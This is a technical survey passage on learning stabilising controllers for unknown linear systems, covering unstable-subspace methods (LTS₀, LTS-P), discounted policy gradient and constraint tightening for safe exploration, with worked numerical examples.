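| Tsiamis and colleagues, regret | factor on √T | in every state | unlimited, but costly | any |
| Zeng and colleagues, 2023 | number of steps | in every state | limited average energy | one static gain after exploration |

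A lower bound for a pair of systems also applies to every class that contains both, however rare they are in it. The class of all robustly coupled systems with q = 10 is hard because it includes the two chains with opposite signs, even if nearly all its other members are easy. An engineer who knows which way the actuator pushes can rule out one of the two chains, so the bound from this pair need not apply.

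Common test systems also have short chains. Recht's cooling model has an input for every heat source, so q = 1. The Boeing 747 model has four states and two inputs, so q can be as low as 2. Tsiamis and colleagues give integrator-like systems and networks as examples of systems with long chains. For such plants, how strongly the inputs reach the unstable modes relative to the noise is a better guide to the difficulty of stabilising them than the number of states.

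An alternative to worst-case analysis is to average over the systems a designer considers possible. *Fundamental Limitations of Data-Driven Control* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives lower bounds on the average loss relative to a controller computed from the true model. The paper's introductory example is estimating a number between −1 and 1 from one measurement with noise variance 0.5. The expected squared error, integrated over the range, is 1.0 for the raw measurement, 0.667 for always answering 0, and 0.392 for a Bayesian estimate. No estimator can get below 0.372.

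Always answering 0 is perfect when the true value is 0 and poor near the ends of the range. He and his colleagues find the same trade-off in control, where a controller that beats the bound for some systems must do worse for others. They call this a waterbed effect. Their loss is quadratic in the distance from the optimal controller, so it does not capture the infinite cost of a gain that fails to stabilise the system. Nobody has yet established a comparable average for the sample complexity of stabilisation.

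The designer can sometimes change the plant instead of the algorithm, for example by adding an actuator halfway along a chain. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) studies learning from recorded data when only part of the state is observed. It proves a lower bound on the data any algorithm needs, including algorithms that feed several past observations to the controller. The hard cases are fragile systems, and the paper argues that reinforcement learning researchers often neglect system design as a way to reduce the data needed for learning.

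## Learning only the unstable part of the system

Almost all the modes are unstable in the systems behind Chen and Hazan's 2^Ω(n) lower bound, but many large plants have few unstable modes. A model of heat spreading through a plate, for example, can have thousands of states and only one mode that grows. The other modes die out without control, so the learner hardly needs to know them, as the batch reactor experiments showed. Hu and colleagues based an algorithm on this observation, LTS₀ ("Learning to Stabilize from Zero").

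### Splitting the state

The eigenvectors of the k unstable modes span a k-dimensional set of states, called the unstable subspace. If the first k coordinates lie along this subspace and the other n − k are perpendicular to it, A has the block rows (M₁, Δ) and (0, M₂). The k × k matrix M₁ has the unstable eigenvalues of A, and M₂ has the stable ones. The zero block means that a state in the unstable subspace stays there if the controller applies no input. Δ describes how much the perpendicular part of the state adds to the unstable part at each step.

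LTS₀ estimates the unstable subspace and M₁, but never Δ or M₂. It has four stages:

1. Apply no input for t₀ steps, until the growing modes dominate and the state lies almost entirely in the unstable subspace. Then record k more states and take the subspace they span as the estimate.
2. Project the recorded states onto this subspace and fit M₁ by least squares.
3. For each input in turn, wait ω steps, apply one pulse in proportion to the current size of the state, and wait τ steps. Subtract the growth that M₁ predicts. What remains, divided by the size of the pulse, is that input's column in B_τ, the matrix of effects on the unstable part τ steps later.
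4. From then on, apply an input only once every τ steps, equal to −B_τ⁻¹M₁^τ times the unstable part of the state.

The whole procedure takes t₀ + k(1 + ω + τ) steps. Here is how it works on a system with one unstable mode:

x₁(t+1) = 1.2 x₁(t) + x₂(t) + u(t)
x₂(t+1) = 0.5 x₂(t) + u(t).

The unstable subspace is the x₁ axis. Without input, a state that starts at (0.6, 0.8) reaches (4.30, 0.025) after five steps. The learner uses the direction of this state to estimate the unstable subspace, an estimate that is off by a third of a degree. The next state is (5.19, 0.0125), so the learner estimates the growth factor as 1.206. It then applies a pulse of 5.19, and three steps later the state is (25.3, 1.3). Growth alone would have taken the first coordinate to about 9.1, so the pulse added 16.2, or 3.12 per unit of input (the correct figure is 3.14). The resulting gain is −1.206³/3.12 ≈ −0.56.

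Learning has taken nine steps. With an input every third step, the size of the state at the start of successive cycles is 25.3, 4.0, 7.8, 1.7 and 2.4. The size rises in some cycles, but in the long run each cycle multiplies it by about 0.56.

### Why the controller waits between inputs

An input that cancels the unstable part also changes the stable part, which then feeds back into the unstable part. The table shows the result for this example when the learner knows the growth factor and the input's effect exactly.

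| Steps between inputs, τ | Gain | Push left in x₂ per unit of x₁ | Long-run factor per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.20 | −1.20 | 1.10 |
| 2 | −0.65 | −0.33 | 0.75 |
| 3 | −0.55 | −0.14 | 0.56 |
| 4 | −0.52 | −0.06 | 0.43 |

A controller that acts at every step makes the state grow, even with a perfect model of the unstable mode. Waiting helps because x₂ halves at each step, but its earlier effect on x₁ grows by a factor of 1.2 per step. The net benefit therefore depends on the product of the two factors, 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. If x₂ decayed by a factor of 0.9 instead, the product would be 1.08, and this controller would fail however long it waited. With the eigenvalues ordered from largest to smallest in absolute value, the general condition is |λ₁|²|λ_(k+1)| < |λ_k|.

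The leak arises because LTS₀ measures the unstable part by perpendicular projection. In the example, the combination z = x₁ + 1.43x₂ follows z(t+1) = 1.2z(t) + 2.43u(t) with no leak, so feedback on z could act at every step. The learner cannot find this combination from the first stage, because by then x₂ has nearly vanished. If A is symmetric, the stable and unstable subspaces are perpendicular and Δ is zero. Hu and colleagues prove that in this case τ = 1 is enough and the eigenvalue condition is unnecessary.

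### The guarantee and its assumptions

With high probability over a random starting state, LTS₀ finds a stabilising controller in O(k log n) steps. The state can therefore grow to at most 2^(O(k log n)), which is polynomial in n for fixed k, compared with 2^(O(n)) for methods that identify the whole system.

The logarithm arises because a random start spreads the state over n directions, leaving about 1/√n of it in any one of them. If the unstable mode grows by a factor of 1.2 per step and the other modes at least halve, the unstable part grows by a factor of at least 2.4 per step relative to the rest. Going from 100 states to 10,000 therefore adds at most about three steps. In the earlier example with 100 states and 20 inputs, a mode growing by 1.2 per step grew 3.2 billion-fold during full identification. If it is the only unstable mode, LTS₀ could finish in roughly 20 steps, and the mode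 would grow about 40-fold in that time, not counting the test pulse.

The theorem assumes no noise and distinct eigenvalues, none with absolute value 1. The inputs must reach every unstable direction with at least a fixed share of their strength. The main version requires exactly as many inputs as unstable modes, although the paper describes a transformation for other cases. The bound omits constants that depend on the eigenvalues, the angle between the two subspaces and the strength of the inputs. According to Hu and colleagues, these constants appear only inside logarithms. However, those logarithms are part of the number of steps, and the state grows exponentially with that number.

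In Hu and colleagues' simulations with three unstable modes, the number of steps grew almost in proportion to log n. Adding noise increased the number of steps, but the amount of noise made little difference. On a system with 128 states and no noise, LTS₀ needed far fewer steps than full identification and kept the state much smaller, but its controller then reduced the state more slowly.

These step counts are optimistic because the experimenters searched, for each system, for the shortest t₀ that gave an accurate enough estimate and the smallest τ that stabilised the system. A learner cannot check either condition without knowing A and B. The experimenters also discarded and repeated runs with numerical problems. Such problems are expected when a system has several unstable modes, because successive states align with the fastest-growing mode and become nearly parallel.

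### Adding noise

*Learning to Stabilize Unknown LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory* (Zhang, Nakahira and Qu, 2024) extended the method to systems with bounded random noise. Its algorithm, LTS₀-N, applies a singular value decomposition to all the states recorded in the first stage and keeps the k perpendicular directions along which the states vary most.

Suppose two modes grow by factors of 1.5 and 1.1 per step and both start at size 1. After 30 steps the slower mode is 11,000 times smaller than the faster one, but it has grown 17-fold and stands out from noise of size 1. The learner can therefore recover the slower mode's direction if it can separate the two modes, which is harder when their growth factors are close.

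LTS₀-N also replaces the fixed waiting time before each pulse with a test. The learner waits until the stable part is a small enough share of the state and the state is large enough compared with the noise. If the noise has size 1 and may be at most 1% of the state, the state has to reach 100. A mode that starts at 1 and grows by a factor of 1.2 per step passes 100 after 26 steps. The learner therefore relies on some growth to make the noise small relative to the state.

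The fourth stage now accepts any design method that stabilises the estimated unstable part, so the system may have fewer inputs than unstable modes. The eigenvalue condition becomes |λ₁||λ_(k+1)| < 1, which is weaker when there are several unstable modes. With d inputs, the state stays below

exp( O( k log k + log(n − k) + d − log gap ) ),

where "gap" is a product of the differences between the reciprocals of the unstable eigenvalues. It is close to zero when two of them nearly coincide. In the worst case this term alone contributes a factor of 2^(O(k²)), which still does not depend on n. Zhang and colleagues don't know whether the term is necessary or comes from their proof.

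They ran 200 trials per setting, and again the number of steps grew at most in proportion to log n. On a system with 128 states, four unstable modes and three inputs, LTS₀-N took fewer steps than LTS₀, Chen and Hazan's method and a classical self-tuning regulator. That comparison shows a single trajectory with very weak noise (standard deviation 0.01), so it gives little evidence of how reliably LTS₀-N outperforms the others.

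### When the learner sees only part of the state

Many plants have sensors for only a few quantities. The learner then observes an output y = Cx plus measurement noise. It cannot look for the unstable subspace directly, because many choices of state coordinates fit the same inputs and outputs equally well.

In *Stabilizing Linear Systems under Partial Observability*, Zhang, Nakahira and Qu (2025) use the response to a pulse instead. The output j + 1 steps after a unit pulse is CA^jB. Suppose this response is 1.2^j + 0.5^j, the sum of one unstable and one stable mode. It first falls from 2 to 1.7, which looks like decay. The values for j = 10 and j = 11 are 6.193 and 7.431. Their ratio is 1.1999, close to the unstable mode's growth factor of 1.2, because the stable mode has almost died out.

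Their algorithm, LTS-P, does the same for k modes. It applies random inputs and estimates the pulse response by least squares. It then arranges the late values in a Hankel matrix, in which each row is the previous one shifted by a step. This matrix is nearly rank k, and a singular value decomposition yields a model with k states. Finally, the algorithm designs a robust controller for this model, treating the unknown stable part as a disturbance.

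The method uses on the order of k² samples, regardless of n. In the worst case, when all the unstable modes share one eigenvalue and one eigenvector, this rises to about k⁴. But the method uses many separate runs, each starting from a zero state, so it doesn't solve the problem on a single trajectory.

The controller can still fail if the stable part responds too strongly. The stable part's gain is its largest amplification of a sustained input, as in robust synthesis. For one unstable mode with factor a and a pulse response of a^j, the best controller tolerates any stable part with a gain below 1/(a² − 1). This limit is 2.27 for a = 1.2, but only 0.33 for a = 2. When a = 1.2, a stable mode with pulse response 0.5^j is within the limit because its gain is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, but one with pulse response 0.6^j has a gain of 2.5 and exceeds it.

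Zhang and colleagues call this the fundamental limit of learning only the unstable part. Beyond the limit, every controller has some stable part of the permitted size that makes the closed loop unstable, even if the learner knows the unstable part perfectly. One controller has to work for all these systems, so the condition is a form of co-stabilisability. Zhang and colleagues believe it also explains the eigenvalue conditions in the two earlier papers. A learner can get around the limit by estimating some of the stable modes too, which leaves a smaller unknown part, but Zhang and colleagues leave analysing this option to future work.

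In simulations with five unstable modes, LTS-P needed shorter runs and fewer of them than two methods that estimate the whole system. However, the comparison of run lengths used 4n runs, so the total data still grew with n. In the comparison of run counts, each run lasted 70 steps. The unstable eigenvalues were drawn between 1.1 and 2, and a mode with an eigenvalue of 1.85 grows by a factor of about 5 × 10¹⁸ in 70 steps, which few real plants would survive.

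### Large simulations with few effective dimensions

*On the sample complexity of stabilizing linear dynamical systems from data* (Werner and Peherstorfer, 2022) reduces the dimension in another way. In a detailed simulation of a fluid, the inputs may move the state only within an r-dimensional space, where r is much smaller than n. The paper proves that r well-chosen states are enough to construct a stabilising controller, whereas identifying even the reduced model takes r + d states. With fewer than r states, no controller can stabilise every system that fits the data.

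The saving of d samples comes from a test that skips the estimates of A and B. Put the recorded states in the columns of a matrix X, the inputs in U and the next states in X⁺, so that X⁺ = AX + BU without noise. If G is a matrix with XG = I, the gain K = UG gives

A + BK = AXG + BUG = X⁺G.

The learner can compute the right-hand side from the data and check its eigenvalues. In the scalar example with a = 1.2 and b = 1, if the state is 1, the input is −1 and the next state is 0.2, this one step shows that K = −1 gives a closed-loop factor of 0.2, although it determines neither a nor b. An input of +1 would have shown only that K = 1 gives a factor of 2.2, so the states and inputs must be chosen well.

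One of their tests is the flow behind a cylinder, with 6,618 equations, six inputs and two unstable modes. They used 180 samples to find a 123-dimensional space and another 125 to compute the controller, which stabilised the flow. A model fitted to the same 125 samples had no unstable modes, so the controller designed from it did nothing. Identifying the reduced model would have taken 129 samples, and identifying the full model 6,624. Nearly all of the saving therefore comes from using the smaller space, and skipping identification saves only four samples.

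The count still depends on r, which is far above the two unstable modes. The experimenters also restarted the system whenever it diverged and chose its starting states, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible in a plant. In *Context-aware controller inference for stabilizing dynamical systems from scarce data* (2022), Werner and Peherstorfer restrict the controller to the unstable dynamics. They find the relevant space using adjoints, which trace the effect of a state backwards through the simulation. For a linear system this means multiplying repeatedly by Aᵀ, which in the two-state example leads to the leak-free combination x₁ + 1.43x₂. They report needing orders of magnitude fewer samples than methods that first identify the full dynamics, and their approach also works for nonlinear systems. Policy gradient methods can also search for a gain within the unstable subspace. *An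 adaptive data sampling strategy for stabilizing dynamical systems via controller inference* (2025) addresses the growth of the state by stabilising the system during data collection.

### When k is unknown or an eigenvalue is close to 1

A learner rarely knows k in advance. LTS₀ and LTS₀-N still work with an overestimate, though they need a few more samples, but an underestimate can leave an unstable mode uncontrolled. LTS-P can estimate k from the data, because the first k singular values of its Hankel matrix grow exponentially with the waiting time while the others shrink. With modes of 1.2 and 0.5, the growing and shrinking singular values differ by a factor of about 40 million after 20 steps. With modes of 1.05 and 0.95, the factor is only about 7, a difference that noise could easily hide.

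Eigenvalues close to 1 are a problem even when k is known, because the learner has to wait for the stable modes to fade relative to the slowest unstable one. With modes of 1.02 and 0.98, the ratio between them takes about 173 steps to grow a thousandfold. A mode of 1.2 in the same system would grow by a factor of about 5 × 10¹³ in that time.

Learning only the unstable part works badly on Recht's cooling model, which has eigenvalues of 1.024, 1.010 and 0.996. The second mode takes about 490 steps to outgrow the third by a factor of 1,000, and in that time the first grows about 120,000-fold. Without noise, full identification needs only about six steps. The model also violates the condition for LTS₀-N, since 1.024 × 0.996 is greater than 1. For such a plant the learner should estimate the whole system. Learning only the unstable part is useful when n is much larger than k and there is a clear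 gap between the growing and the decaying modes. An engineer can often judge both from the physics of the plant.

### Many unstable modes and few inputs

Learning only the unstable modes saves little if the system has many of them. *A Memory Efficient Unified Algorithm for Online Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Ran-Milo, Assos and Hazan, 2026) shows that such a system may be impractical to control with few inputs, even if its dynamics are known exactly.

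If two modes with growth factors 2 and 3 start at zero and one input drives both equally, a test input of 1 sets both growing. The shortest way to return them to zero is to follow it with inputs of −5 and then 6. With a third mode of factor 4, the full sequence becomes 1, −9, 26, −24. The corrections grow quickly relative to the test input with each added mode, because the same input has to return every mode to zero.

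The paper measures this by the input dynamic range, the ratio of the largest input to the smallest nonzero one. For k distinct real modes that each grow by at least 1 + η per step, and d inputs, the range is at least

(δ/√d) · η/(2(1 + η)) · (1 + η/2)^(k/d)

with probability 1 − δ over a random direction of the first input. With one input the direction doesn't matter, and the bound holds for every nonzero sequence that brings the state to zero. For 50 modes that at least double each step, a single input needs a range of about 160 million. An actuator with a maximum of 10 would then have to make its smallest corrections accurately at less than a ten-millionth of a unit. With five inputs and δ = 0.5, the bound falls to about 3. What matters is therefore the number of unstable modes per input.

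The same paper presents a method for predicting the output of a system with few difficult modes. Its measure of difficulty, the instability complexity, counts unstable modes, complex modes that decay slowly, and repeated eigenvalues with too few independent eigenvectors. It excludes real modes that decay, however slowly, because a small set of fixed filters can approximate their combined response. The predictor combines these filters with a short window of recent inputs and a few past outputs. The number of parameters it must learn grows in proportion to the instability complexity, up to logarithmic factors, and not with n. The learner does not have to know the instability complexity in advance. Ran-Milo and colleagues also prove that a predictor built from fixed filters with bounded coefficients needs at least as many filters as the instability complexity to work on every system.

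The test system had 503 states and an instability complexity of 3, made up of one mode with factor 1.3 and a slowly decaying complex pair. Each method had 16 parameters to learn. The combined predictor's squared error, relative to that of always predicting zero, was below 2 × 10⁻⁸ in all five runs. The next best method, which used only past outputs and recent inputs, never got below 10⁻⁵.

The guarantee applies only while something other than the learner keeps the output bounded, as when a pilot flies an unstable helicopter and the learner watches. In the experiment, the inputs cancelled the growing mode by using its exact growth factor, 1.3, which a learner starting from scratch would not know. Ran-Milo and colleagues leave building a stabilising controller from the predictor to future work.

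## Stabilising without a model by policy gradients

Policy gradient, one of the model-free methods Recht tried on the moving mass, measures the cost of a gain and then changes the gain in a direction that lowers it. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Fazel, Ge and colleagues, 2018) proved that policy gradient finds the optimal LQR gain from a polynomial amount of data, although the cost is not a convex function of the gain.

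Policy gradient search has to start from a stabilising gain, because the cost is infinite at and around any other gain, which leaves no gradient to follow. Finding that first gain was an open problem until Perdomo, Umenberger and Simchowitz (2021) solved it in *Stabilizing Dynamical Systems via Policy Gradient Methods* by changing the cost.

### Discounting the future

They multiply the cost of step t by g^t, where the discount factor g lies between 0 and 1. Because the cost is quadratic, this is the same as multiplying the state and the input by g^(t/2). The rescaled state follows

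x(t+1) = √g (A + BK) x(t),

so the discounted cost of the true system equals the ordinary cost of a damped system with matrices √g A and √g B. It is finite whenever √g times the spectral radius of A + BK is below 1. The theory assumes no noise. Each run starts from a random state, and its cost is the total over all steps.

In the scalar example with a = 1.2 and b = 1, the zero gain has finite cost when g is below 1/1.44, or about 0.69. Take g = 0.5, Q = R = 1 and starting states of variance 1. The zero gain then costs 3.57 on average, while a gain of 0.01 costs 3.73 and a gain of −0.01 costs 3.43, so the learner should lower the gain. If b were −1, the last two costs would swap, so the learner can also infer the sign of b from the comparison. With many states, the learner perturbs all the entries of K in a random direction, compares the cost of K plus the perturbation with the cost of K minus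 it, and averages over many pairs.

Following the slope to the minimum gives a gain of −0.54 and a true closed-loop factor of 0.66. A single discounted problem is enough here, but not in general. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for the matrix A with diagonal entries 0 and 2, every choice of cost matrices and discount has some controllable system on which the best discounted gain fails. The scalar system also fails when its input is weakened to b = 0.1. At g = 0.5 its best gain is −0.20, and the true factor is still 1.18. This happens because a heavy discount gives future growth little weight, and a weak input needs more control effort to correct that growth.

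### Raising the discount in stages

The remedy is to raise g gradually:

1. Start with K = 0 and a discount below 1/ρ², where ρ is the spectral radius of A.
2. Improve the gain by policy gradient at the current discount.
3. Raise the discount, but only so far that the new gain still has finite cost.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the discount reaches 1.

Step 3 is possible because improving the gain creates a margin. Zhao, Fu and You (2021) point out in *Learning Stabilizing Controllers of Linear Systems via Discount Policy Gradient* that gradient steps move the gain away from the boundary where its cost becomes infinite.

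Perdomo and colleagues find the next discount by trial, looking for one that makes the current gain between 2.5 and 8 times as expensive. Zhao, Fu and You (2022), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Gradient Methods for Stabilizing Linear Systems*, replaced this search with a formula. For a gain K with discounted cost J, let xᵀPx be the cost from state x. On the damped system, xᵀPx falls at every step by xᵀ(Q + KᵀRK)x. Raising the discount from g to g′ makes the next state larger, but xᵀPx still falls if

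(1 − g/g′) P < Q + KᵀRK,

where the inequality must hold along every direction of the state. J is the sum of P's eigenvalues, so it is at least as large as the biggest of them. If s is the smallest eigenvalue of Q + KᵀRK, the learner can therefore safely multiply g by anything less than 1 + α, with

α = s / (J − s).

The learner chooses Q, R and K and measures J, so it can compute α without knowing A or B. To allow for measurement error, Zhao and colleagues put twice the measured cost into the formula. Zeng and colleagues use the same rule to search for one controller that stabilises several known systems.

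The table shows the loop for b = 0.1, with exact costs. The learner raises the discount by 90% of the permitted amount each time.

| Round | Discount g | Best gain | True factor | Limit on the next discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 1.18 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.70 | −0.98 | 1.10 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.81 | −2.11 | 0.989 | 1.02 |

After the third round, the discount passes 1 and the learner stops with a gain that only just stabilises the system. Perdomo and colleagues add a final round at g = 1. In this example, that round would give the optimal gain of −3.84 and a factor of 0.82.

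### The guarantees

Perdomo and colleagues prove that their method stops within 64 (tr P)⁴ log(1/g₀) rounds, where g₀ is the starting discount and tr P is the optimal undiscounted cost. Each round takes a polynomial number of gradient and cost measurements. The bound of Zhao and colleagues grows only in proportion to the cost level the learner must reach in each round. For the example in the table, with that level set at twice the optimal cost, the two bounds are about 220 million and 72 rounds, and the actual number was three.

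Zhao and colleagues also bound the total number of runs. Up to logarithms in n, it is proportional to

n² d log ρ,

multiplied by a polynomial in the norms of the system matrices and the optimal cost. In their proof, each gradient takes about n runs and each round takes about nd gradient steps. The factor log ρ comes from the number of rounds needed to raise the discount from about 1/ρ² to 1.

Without that factor, the bound matches the best known one for policy gradient that starts from a stabilising gain. Starting without a stabilising controller adds only a logarithmic factor when the learner can reset the system, whereas on a single trajectory it can make the state exponentially large. The bound's polynomial dependence on the optimal cost still matters, because this cost can grow exponentially along a chain of states.

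### How large the state becomes

In a simulator, the learner can run the damped system directly, so the state shrinks in every run. On a physical plant, it can only discount the recorded costs, and the state still grows at its true rate until the run ends.

These runs can be long. In the first round of the example, 14 steps are enough to measure the cost of the zero gain to within 1%, and the state grows 13-fold. At the start of the second round the gain is −0.20 and the discount is 0.70, close to the limit of 0.72, so the discounted cost builds up slowly. Measuring it to the same accuracy takes about 150 steps, while the true state grows by a factor of about 5 × 10¹⁰. If the learner had used only half of the permitted increase, 28 steps would have been enough, and the state would have grown 100-fold. A cautious schedule needs more rounds but keeps the state much smaller, so it is the better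 choice for physical equipment.

Resets prevent growth from carrying over between runs, but they do not limit it within a run. The published experiments used simulations, which avoids this problem. Perdomo and colleagues tested their method on a simulated pole balanced on a cart, with 5,000 runs of 1,000 steps for each cost estimate and 200 gradient steps per round. None of their 20 trials took more than nine rounds, or nine billion steps, which is about 14 years of operation at the simulated rate of 20 steps a second. They did not tune these settings, and in the easiest case found that 40 gradient steps and runs of 400 steps were enough. They also computed gradients by automatic differentiation, which requires the simulator's equations and so is impossible on a plant whose equations are unknown.

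### Gradients in the unstable subspace

The n² in the bound makes it large for systems with many states, even when few modes are unstable. In *Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation*, Toso, Ye and Anderson (2025) reduce this dependence by searching only for gains of the form K = θΦᵀ. The k columns of Φ span the unstable subspace of Aᵀ, which gives the leak-free combinations of states described in the previous section. Any θ that stabilises these combinations therefore stabilises the whole system.

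The number of runs falls to the order of k² d log ρ. In their conference slides, Toso and colleagues give the example of an aircraft with about 20 states and two unstable modes, for which k² is a hundredth of n².

Their main test adds 26 stable modes to a linear cart-pole model with four states and one input. The method reached g = 1 in about 200 rounds, compared with about 1,200 for the method of Zhao and colleagues on all 30 states. The added modes made this an easy case because they at least halve at every step and interact with the cart-pole only through the shared input. Two of the three modes the paper counts as unstable have an eigenvalue of exactly 1, which the theorem excludes. The method probably still found the subspace because all the other modes decay so fast.

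The runs in this test lasted 50 steps and used the undamped system, whose fastest mode grows by a factor of 2.12 per step. With zero gain, that mode grows by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁶ over a run.

Learning Φ also requires data. The learner starts the system once at each of the n unit vectors, applies no input and records the next state. It then uses these records to multiply repeatedly by Aᵀ. Toso and colleagues count this as n extra samples, which is few compared with n²d. But the state that follows the i-th unit vector is the i-th column of A, so these n one-step runs already give all of A. Another d one-step runs from a zero state, each with a different input set to 1, would give B. For the test system, 31 one-step runs in total would have been enough to compute the optimal gain from the Riccati equation, whereas the policy gradient search used at least 24,000 runs of 50 steps.

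The comparison assumes no noise, as the theorem and the experiments do. With noise, one-step runs would give only estimates of A and B, and the learner would have to average over repeated runs. Toso and colleagues leave learning from noisy data to future work.

### When the learner sees only outputs

Avoiding a model is more attractive when the learner observes p outputs, y = Cx, and may not know how many states the system has. In *Model-Free Output Feedback Stabilization via Policy Gradient Methods*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2026) search for a gain K such that u = Ky stabilises the system.

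The stabilising gains can then form several separate regions, and the gradient of the cost can vanish at gains that are far from optimal. The learner therefore follows the gradient until it is smaller than a tolerance ε, rather than until the cost reaches a given level, and then raises the discount by a rule like that of Zhao and colleagues. The discount is certain to reach 1 only if all the gains at which the learner might stop have costs below a common limit. Zhang and colleagues assume this, and prove it for a narrow class of systems with one input, one unstable mode and a symmetric A.

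Their bound on the number of runs is proportional to d²p² log ρ / ε⁴. It does not contain n explicitly, but it includes a polynomial in the system's norms and the limit on the cost.

In simulations, the method stabilised a three-state system of the kind covered by the proof and a cart-pole model that the proof does not cover. On the cart-pole, the discount rose from 0.1 to 1 within 150 rounds in all ten runs. The cart-pole model sets gravity to 1 m/s², about a tenth of its value on Earth, so the pole's lean grows by a factor of only 1.37 a step, compared with about 2.7 under normal gravity.

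### What a model saves

The table compares the data requirements, ignoring constants and logarithms. The first two rows describe methods from earlier sections and assume no noise.

| Method | Data | What the learner must know | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying A and B | n + d steps | nothing about A and B | none |
| Identifying the unstable part (LTS₀) | k log n steps | k, and that the stable modes decay fast enough | none |
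| Zhao and colleagues | n²d runs | bounds on ρ and the optimal cost | before every run |
| Toso and colleagues | k²d runs and n single steps | k and a bound on ρ | before every run, and to each unit vector |
| Zhang and colleagues | d²p²/ε⁴ runs | bounds on ρ and on the norms of B and C | before every run |

Zhao and colleagues consider n² comparable with the model-based n, because a run returns one number (its cost) and an observed state contains n numbers. This understates the gap. With 100 states and 20 inputs, identification takes 120 steps, or 12,000 numbers, while n²d is 200,000 runs, each of many steps. Policy gradient also discards most of the available information by reducing each run to its cost. A controller that applies u = Kx already has to measure x at every step, so recording the states would require no extra sensors.

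In return, the learner measures the cost of each gain on the system itself, so it avoids the modelling errors that can make a certainty-equivalent gain fail. The procedure also works when the learner lacks a good model structure. For a linear system with a fully observed state, these advantages do not seem to justify the additional runs.

### Resets as a resource

The experimenter must also be able to start each run from a random state that varies equally in every direction. For a pendulum, that means setting both its angle and its speed, which is harder than returning it to rest.

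Such resets are realistic in a simulator and on some laboratory equipment, such as a small pendulum that a person can catch and release. They are also natural in batch processes, where every batch begins with fresh material, although the operator may control only some of the starting conditions. An aircraft in flight cannot be reset this way. Even where resets are possible, Toso and colleagues warn that collecting so many runs can be slow, expensive and dangerous to people nearby.

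Resets also help model-based learners, as the batch reactor experiments showed, so a fair comparison gives both kinds of learner the same resets. For linear systems, the model-based learner then needs far less data.

A simulator provides unlimited resets, but someone has to build it, usually from equations that already describe the plant. The user can then obtain A and B from n + d one-step simulator runs and solve the Riccati equation. Whichever method produces the gain, it stabilises the real plant only if the simulator is accurate enough.

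## State limits and nonlinear systems

A stabilising gain keeps the state bounded, but the bound may be too large for the plant. In the scalar example with a = 1.2, b = 1 and disturbances of at most 1, the gain −0.3 keeps the state within 10 of zero. If the state is a temperature deviation and the equipment fails at 5 degrees, seven consecutive disturbances of +1 are enough to destroy it. Under the same disturbances, the gain −0.79 keeps the state within 1.7. A limit can also come from the model, because a controller designed for an upright pendulum may fail once the pendulum leans too far for the linear equation to be accurate.

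### Three guarantees

The weakest of the usual guarantees is that the state stays bounded with high probability. StabL guarantees this, but before stabilisation its bound grows exponentially with the system's dimensions. Such a guarantee doesn't help an operator with a 5-degree limit, who needs the state to stay inside a given set at every step.

A third guarantee is that the state returns to a target from every point of some region, called a region of attraction. If the actuator in the scalar example cannot exceed 10 and there is no noise, the largest such region lies between −50 and 50. A state that stays within its limits may never return to the target, and one that returns from every starting point may still break a limit on the way, because a stable closed loop can enlarge the state before shrinking it.

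Under normally distributed noise, no controller can keep the state within fixed limits forever. With noise of variance 1, even the gain −1.2, which cancels everything except the latest disturbance, leaves a state whose size exceeds 4 about 63 times in a million steps. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2025) therefore limits the expected next state, ax + bu, before noise is added. *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, 2026) instead allows the state to break each limit with a small probability at each step. A probability of 5% permits about 50 violations in a thousand steps, which may be acceptable for office temperature but not for boiler pressure.

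### Tightening the limits

For linear systems with bounded disturbances, a learner can stay within hard limits by constraint tightening. It subtracts an allowance for its model's error from the limits and explores within the stricter limits that result.

Suppose the scalar state must stay between −2 and 2. The learner estimates that a = 1.2 and b = 1, and knows that each estimate is accurate to within ε. It applies the gain −1.2, which makes the estimated closed-loop factor zero. The true factor can be as large as 2.2ε, so the state can reach 1/(1 − 2.2ε). The learner can use any remaining margin below 2 to perturb the input.

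| Error bound ε | Largest state without perturbations | Largest safe perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.94 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.79 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 1.28 | 0.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.12 | 0.74 |
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.95 |

A learner with a poor model can explore only gently, so it learns slowly at first. With an error bound of ε = 0.3, it cannot start exploring, even though it already knows that the gain −1.2 stabilises the system. The same is true for every error bound between about 0.23 and 0.45, and no other fixed gain does better. Keeping the state within a limit therefore requires a more accurate model than stabilising the system does.

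With many states, a limit on the state is a non-convex condition on K. Dean, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, avoid this by optimising the closed-loop responses, which are the effects of each past disturbance on the present state and input. For the gain −0.3, the responses of the state are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. If no disturbance exceeds 1 in size, the state cannot exceed the sum of the absolute values of these responses, which is 10. The limits are convex conditions on the responses, so a solver can handle them together with the allowance for model error. The method treats the learner's own perturbations as additional noise. If the solver finds a solution, the resulting controller keeps the true system within its limits while the learner collects data.

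Dean and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a moving mass, with limits of 8 on the states and 4 on the input, and disturbances of at most 0.1. The learner began with errors of up to 0.1 in its estimate of each matrix and could still safely add perturbations of up to 0.5. Near-optimal control required better estimates. The optimization problem they used to bound the cost had no solution when the errors were 0.05 or more, but at 0.03 the loss from tightening was small.

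### The effect of limits on regret

In that method the controller improves only after the learner has finished collecting data. *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (Li, Das and colleagues, 2021) updates the controller during a single trajectory. This controller sets the input to a weighted sum of recent disturbances, which it reconstructs from the estimated model.

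Updating the controller can break a limit even if the old and new controllers are each safe. After the switch, the state still contains the response to the old controller's inputs, and neither controller's safety calculation covers the combination of old and new inputs. Li and colleagues therefore change the weights gradually, passing through an intermediate controller that meets both the old and the new tightened limits. They tighten the limits a little further to leave room for the transition.

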